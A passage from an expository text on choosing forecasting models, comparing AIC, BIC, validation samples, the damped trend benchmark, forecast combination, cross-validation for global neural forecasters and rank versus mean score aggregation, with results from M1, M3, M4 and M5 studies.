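The forecast h steps ahead is ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ, where ℓₜ is the current level and bₜ is the current trend. Setting φ to 1 gives Holt's method, which continues the trend at its full size, and dropping the trend term gives simple exponential smoothing. With φ = 0.9, an 18-step forecast adds about 7.6 times the current trend to the level, while Holt's method adds 18 times the trend.

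Most of the studies measure accuracy by percentage error, the absolute error divided by the actual value. The M3 organisers used a symmetric version that divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast. AIC estimates the one-step log score, so these studies test it on a different loss and mostly at longer horizons.

### AIC against a withheld stretch

Billah, King and colleagues (2005), in *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, compared three ways of choosing an exponential smoothing method for a series. The first withholds the end of the sample and picks the method that forecasts it best. The second always uses the most general method, on the assumption that its fitted parameters will reduce it to a simpler one when that suits the data. The third fits the methods by maximum likelihood and chooses among them with an information criterion. This last approach did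 best in simulations and on M3 series, provided the criterion was AIC.

Billah and colleagues' most general method was Holt's, with seasonal terms for monthly and quarterly data. Their result therefore doesn't show that AIC beats a damped trend, a stronger rival. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, add that the differences were small and that Billah and colleagues suspected their validation samples were too short.

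A short validation sample makes it much harder to identify the better forecast, whereas AIC uses the whole series. In the earlier example of two forecasts half a noise standard deviation apart, identifying the better one with 95% probability took about 43 periods. With six withheld values, the length of the annual M3 test period, the probability is only 73%.

Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, describe AIC as "slightly better, on average" than validation on withheld data for choosing among the common exponential smoothing methods.

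### Whether starting values count as parameters

Snyder and Ord also ask whether p should include the models' starting values when the analyst estimates them from the data. These values are a level, a trend and, for seasonal data, a seasonal pattern. A monthly seasonal pattern that sums to zero has 11 free values, so counting them adds 22 to the AIC of every monthly seasonal model.

In simple exponential smoothing with known α and known error variance, estimating the starting level improves the in-sample fit by 1 on average on the −2 log-likelihood scale, like any other coefficient in a Gaussian model. But an error in the starting level shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each observation. With α = 0.3 and 60 observations, less than a billionth of it is left when forecasting begins, so it has almost no effect on forecast accuracy. By the reasoning used to derive AIC, the correct penalty for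 forecasting the rest of the same series is therefore about 1, halfway between the 2 for counting the starting level as a parameter and the 0 for ignoring it. A penalty of 2 would be right for predicting a second series that started from the same level.

If α is 0, the level never moves, and the starting level is an ordinary mean, which has a penalty of 2. Seasonal patterns are usually nearer to this case because the model revises each month's value only once a year. If each revision corrects a tenth of the error, about 59% of an error in the starting pattern remains after five years of data. Counting seasonal starting values in full is therefore easier to defend than counting the starting level in full, at least for short series.

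### Criteria that disagree

Exponential smoothing models have few parameters, but the criteria can still choose differently. The damped trend has three more parameters than simple exponential smoothing if we count the starting trend. It has to lower −2 log-likelihood by at least these amounts before each criterion prefers it:

| Observations | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
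| 60 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| 120 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |

An improvement of 10 persuades AIC and BIC at 20 observations, but AIC and AICc at 60.

Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos (2023), in *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria*, compared in-sample accuracy, information criteria and cross-validation for choosing among exponential smoothing models, using a large set of real series from the M4 forecasting competition. The methods often chose different models, some favoured more complex models than others, and the choice of method could reduce accuracy. Selecting by in-sample error, with no penalty for complexity, worked well, especially when the error was computed only on the most recent observations.

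This need not contradict the earlier discussion of optimism. Three needless parameters lower the in-sample loss by about 3, which matters only when the candidates are nearly tied, and then a wrong choice does little harm to the forecasts. If the behaviour of a series has changed, the early errors may distort the choice of model more than the missing penalty does. This argument holds only for a small family of models. In regressions with dozens of possible predictors, choosing by unpenalised fit would always give the largest model.

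The penalty can also be learned from data. In *Empirical Information Criteria for Time Series Forecasting Model Selection*, Billah, Hyndman and Koehler propose a criterion for organisations that forecast many series at once. Like AIC, it subtracts a function of the number of parameters from the log-likelihood, but the analyst tunes that function to the forecasting task. On seasonally adjusted M3 data, it did better than AIC and BIC at choosing among simple exponential smoothing with and without a constant drift, Holt's method and the damped trend. A tuned penalty can account for factors that AIC's derivation leaves out, such as longer horizons, percentage errors and the uncertain status of starting values. However, tuning requires a collection of similar series of similar length, which an analyst with a single series lacks.

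### The damped trend as a benchmark

A selection method should at least beat using one good method for every series, and the damped trend is surprisingly hard to beat. In 2002 Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues used AIC to choose among as many as 24 exponential smoothing models for each series. The table compares their errors with published results for the damped trend on the same series, averaged over all horizons. The errors are ordinary percentage errors for M1, an earlier competition, and symmetric percentage errors for M3.

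| Data | Series | Damped trend for all (%) | AIC choice for each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1,001 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| M3 annual | 645 | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 14.6 | 14.5 |

With every M3 forecast in the table weighted equally, the average error is 14.0% for the damped trend and 14.2% for AIC selection. The gap is much wider at long horizons in M1, where the errors 18 months ahead were 21.7% for the damped trend and 29.0% for AIC selection. AIC selection does better at the shortest horizons in the quarterly and monthly M3 data, as expected of a criterion built on one-step errors.

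The two columns come from different programs, and details of the fitting matter about as much as the method of selection. In *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing*, Gardner (2009) fitted the damped trend to all 3,003 series twice, first with starting values from a regression line through the first five observations and then with starting values from a line through the whole fitting period. Over all series and horizons, the symmetric errors were 13.5% and 13.8% respectively, against 13.6% for the competition version. The first version was better by half a point on annual data and worse by 0.4 points on quarterly data.

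Gardner explains the damped trend method's record by arguing that fitting it already amounts to model selection. The optimal parameters often fall at the edge of their range, where the method reduces to a simpler one. With the first set of starting values, only 43% of the series kept a full damped trend. Another 25% reduced to simple exponential smoothing with a drift that dies away, 10% to Holt's method, and 10% to a random walk with some form of drift. Simple exponential smoothing without drift appeared in fewer than 1% of the series, and a random walk without drift never appeared.

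This is an unusual form of selection, because Gardner minimised the in-sample squared error without a penalty. A simpler method results only when a fitted parameter reaches its limit. The damping itself is an equally plausible explanation for the good results. Shrinking a projected trend has much the same effect as averaging a model with a trend and a model without one, and in the earlier two-model calculations, averaging predicted better than choosing one model when the disputed term was weak. Short economic series often have trends that are real but poorly estimated.

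The two papers led by Billah, the 2002 study and Gardner's study all use M3 data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate collections would be. The series within M3 are also not fully independent, since a recession makes many economic forecasts less accurate at once.

### One method for all series or one for each

*Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* (Fildes, 1989) distinguishes two ways to choose a forecasting method. Aggregate selection applies the method that has done best over the whole collection to every series, while individual selection picks a method for each series separately. Fildes used 263 telecommunications series, most of which had a steady trend and no seasonality. One method designed for such data outperformed the others, so individual selection could only add noise.

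Fildes and Petropoulos returned to the question with more varied data, the 998 monthly M3 series with at least 126 observations, each cut to that length. They used the first 48 observations for the initial fit, the next 42 for validation and the last 36 for testing, and forecast up to 18 months ahead from a rolling origin. The 12 candidates included random walks, several kinds of exponential smoothing, an automatic ARIMA routine and Theta, which had the best record in the M3 competition. Theta is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus half the trend of the series.

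They tried four selection rules. One picked the method with the smallest in-sample squared error. The other three used forecast errors from the validation period, measured one step ahead, at the same horizon as the forecast, or averaged over all 18 horizons. They ran every rule on all 4,083 possible pools of two or more of the 12 methods.

The in-sample rule did badly. In pools of two to four methods whose errors were not too similar, it beat aggregate selection in 28% of pools, compared with 88% for the rule that averaged over horizons. In pools of nine or more such methods, the figures were 6% and 100%. Spiliotis and colleagues got better results with in-sample errors, but they compared models from one family and did best with recent observations. Here the rule used every fitted error, and the pool mixed random walks with flexible ARIMA models.

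These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the pools draw on the same 12 methods and the same 998 series. The errors themselves differ much less than the percentages do. The table gives the median, across series, of each series' average percentage error. For the three general strategies, it shows a typical pool. The data in the second column come from a British maker of household products and are described below.

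| Strategy | 998 M3 series (%) | 251 company series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the methods | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| Damped trend on seasonally adjusted data | 7.5 | 30.1 |
| Aggregate selection | 7.4 | 31.4 |
| Individual selection, averaged over horizons | 7.2 | 29.3 |
| Recommended strategy | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Best method for each series, known afterwards | 5.3 | – |

Individual selection improved on the damped trend by 0.3 percentage points on M3. Simple exponential smoothing of the seasonally adjusted data, used for every series, had an error of 7.3%, so the gain over that method was about 0.1 points. The 5.3% that Fildes and Petropoulos point to as the room left for better selection overstates that room, because a method chosen after seeing the test data wins partly by luck, and choosing this way would appear to reduce the error even if all 12 methods were equally good.

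The test data are also more limited than the 19 test origins suggest. Forecasts for the 18 months after one origin cover 17 of the same months as forecasts from the next, and the 36 test months contain only two separate 18-month periods.

Splitting the series into groups made more difference. Individual selection helped most for seasonal series and series on which no single method dominated. It also helped when the ranking of the methods stayed stable over the validation period, because past accuracy then predicts future accuracy. For series without seasonality, the error of individual selection was 4.6%, compared with 4.3% for aggregate selection.

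From these results Fildes and Petropoulos recommended a strategy for each of ten groups. On the M3 data, every recommendation beat the damped trend, with errors 1.7% to 11% lower. But they had chosen each one for its low error on those same test data. They also tested the recommendations on the company series, with 40 months of history each, a horizon of three months and two forecast origins. There, only five of the ten beat the damped trend. The recommendation for seasonal series was 6.7% worse, which they attribute partly to the short history. The M3 errors were optimistic for the reason given in the first section, except that here the data had been used to choose strategies rather than to fit parameters.

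### Combining forecasts

The plain average came last on the M3 series and first on the company's. Both can happen because the gain from averaging depends on how accurate each forecast is and how correlated their errors are. If two unbiased forecasts have errors of variance 1 and correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2. That is 0.85 when ρ is 0.7, the level above which Fildes and Petropoulos call a pool highly correlated. The errors of Theta and simple exponential smoothing had a correlation of 0.98 in their data, so averaging that pair would reduce the error variance by about 1%. If one forecast instead has an error variance of 2 and ρ is 0.5, the average has an error variance of 1.10, which is worse than the better forecast alone.

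The M3 pools included methods that ignored seasonality. An equal-weight average includes those methods' forecasts, while selection can exclude them, so selection improved relative to averaging as the pools grew. With only a year of validation forecasts, as in the company data, there was too little evidence to select the right method, and averaging worked better. The average also did well on M3 series where the methods' accuracy rankings kept changing. Its error on those series was 8.3%, the same as for individual selection and below the 8.7% of the damped trend.

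Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018) write that decades of evidence favour combining forecasts over selecting one, and that this is because the best model is hard to identify. They recommend a compromise called pooling, which discards the weaker forecasts and combines the rest. In their experiments, pooling beat both selection and combination under various conditions. Akaike weights are meant as a similar compromise, but they require likelihoods for the same data on the same scale, which may not be available for a pool of unrelated forecasting methods.

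### Macroeconomic series

Economists more often choose the number of lags in an autoregression. In 2006 Marcellino, Stock and Watson compared autoregressive forecasts of 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, using rolling-origin evaluation. They fixed the number of lags at 4 or 12, or chose it by AIC or BIC. They forecast up to two years ahead in two ways, by fitting a separate regression for each horizon and by applying a one-month-ahead model repeatedly.

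The repeated one-month forecasts were usually more accurate than the direct ones, particularly when the model could include many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. This is a point in favour of AIC over BIC here, because a one-month model that omits a useful lag carries the mistake into every later step. In the earlier example of a series that depends only on its value two periods back, a one-lag model applied twice forecasts about zero, while a direct two-step regression captures the dependence.

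### Models trained on many series

All the methods so far fit each series separately. Many newer forecasters are global, meaning one neural network learns from a whole collection of series. The analyst can then hold out time periods, as usual, or hold out entire series.

Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared time-wise and series-wise cross-validation using ten neural architectures and 11 datasets. The datasets contained 5,776 series in all and included the monthly and quarterly parts of M1 and M3. Horizons were 4 quarters, 12 months or 14 days. In time-wise cross-validation, they trained on all the available series and tested on the last part of each. In the series-wise schemes, they trained on the earlier values of some series and tested on the later values of others. For the final test, they held out the last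 two horizons of every series and also excluded 30% of the series from training, to imitate new products or customers.

They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the mean absolute error divided by that of a naive seasonal forecast. They ran everything three times with different random seeds, so each scheme chose an architecture 33 times.

| Scheme | Average miss in estimating the error | Best architecture chosen | Final error, with new series | Final error, no new series |
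|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-wise | 0.109 | 9 of 33 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Series-wise, one split | 0.141 | 12 of 33 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| Series-wise, five folds | 0.124 | 8 of 33 | 0.877 | 0.861 |
| Series-wise, five random subsets | 0.140 | 10 of 33 | 0.857 | 0.859 |

The middle three columns come from the test with new series. Time-wise cross-validation estimated the error most accurately, but the architectures it chose had a higher average final error than those chosen by any of the other six schemes. A scheme can misestimate every architecture's error by a similar amount and still rank the architectures correctly, just as a shared noise term cancels when we compare two AICs.

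However, the evidence for a reversal is weak. A lead of 12 correct choices to 9 could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference in final error comes from one dataset, 21 daily weather series, on which the time-wise choice had an error of 1.115 and the single split 0.920. Without it, the averages would be 0.859 for time-wise, 0.852 for the single split and 0.870 for five folds. When Cerqueira and colleagues left all the series in the training data, time-wise validation gave both the best estimates of error and the best final forecasts. Their advice to match the scheme to the expected future seems right whatever the size of the effect, so an analyst who must forecast new series should test on series that the model hasn't seen.

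### How the averaging of scores changes the winner

Comparing models on thousands of series also requires a way to combine the results. One can divide each series' score by a measure of its scale and take the mean, or rank the models on each series and average the ranks, which avoids choosing a scale. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, show that the two methods can pick different models, and that average ranks can be wrong however many series there are.

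Their clearest example uses the quantile score. A shop that wants to run out of stock in only 1% of periods needs a forecast of the 99% quantile of demand. For that quantile, the penalty is 0.02 per unit when the forecast is too high and 1.98 per unit when it is too low. Suppose demand is standard normal, so that the true quantile is 2.33, and a wrong model with a standard deviation of 0.85 gives 1.98. In most periods demand is below both figures, and the wrong model scores better by 0.007. In the 1% of periods when demand exceeds 2.33, it scores worse by 0.69.

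In a test period of four observations, there is a 91% chance that none exceeds 1.98. The wrong model wins all those series and therefore has much the better average rank. Corani and colleagues simulated 100,000 test periods of each length. The share won by the wrong model was:

| Test observations | Whole distribution | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 59% | 91% |
| 28 | 31% | 38% | 58% |
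| 100 | 16% | 29% | 37% |

The column for the whole distribution uses the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the quantile score over all levels. The mean score favoured the true model in every cell. Ranks can favour the wrong model because they depend on the median difference between two models' scores, while a scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution has the best mean score. The median score, the share of series on which a model scores best, and averages of score ratios can also favour the wrong model.

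Corani and colleagues then compared a Poisson with a negative binomial distribution on three datasets of real demand that is often zero. The largest was the M5 competition's 30,490 daily product series, with 1,941 observations each and up to 28 test days. The other two were 3,000 series of car parts, with up to 6 test months, and 5,000 of aircraft spares, with up to 12. On M5 at the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson ranked better in short test periods and the negative binomial in longer ones. At 99.5%, the Poisson ranked better even with all 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both quantiles, at every test length and with each of three scales. Ranks and mean scaled scores conflicted in the same way on the other two datasets.

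Nobody knows the true model for these series. Corani and colleagues consider the negative binomial correct because the ranks shift in its favour as the test period lengthens, and because real demand varies more than a Poisson allows. On M5, the Poisson scored better at the 75% and 83.5% quantiles under both ways of averaging, so the better model also depends on which part of the distribution matters to the user.

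Fildes and Petropoulos's main measure is a median over series, which gives no extra weight to the worst failures, so their results are open to a similar doubt. When they repeated the analysis with the mean percentage error and with a relative error, the broad pattern held, but individual selection won in fewer pools, notably on the full set of series and when the pools were large.
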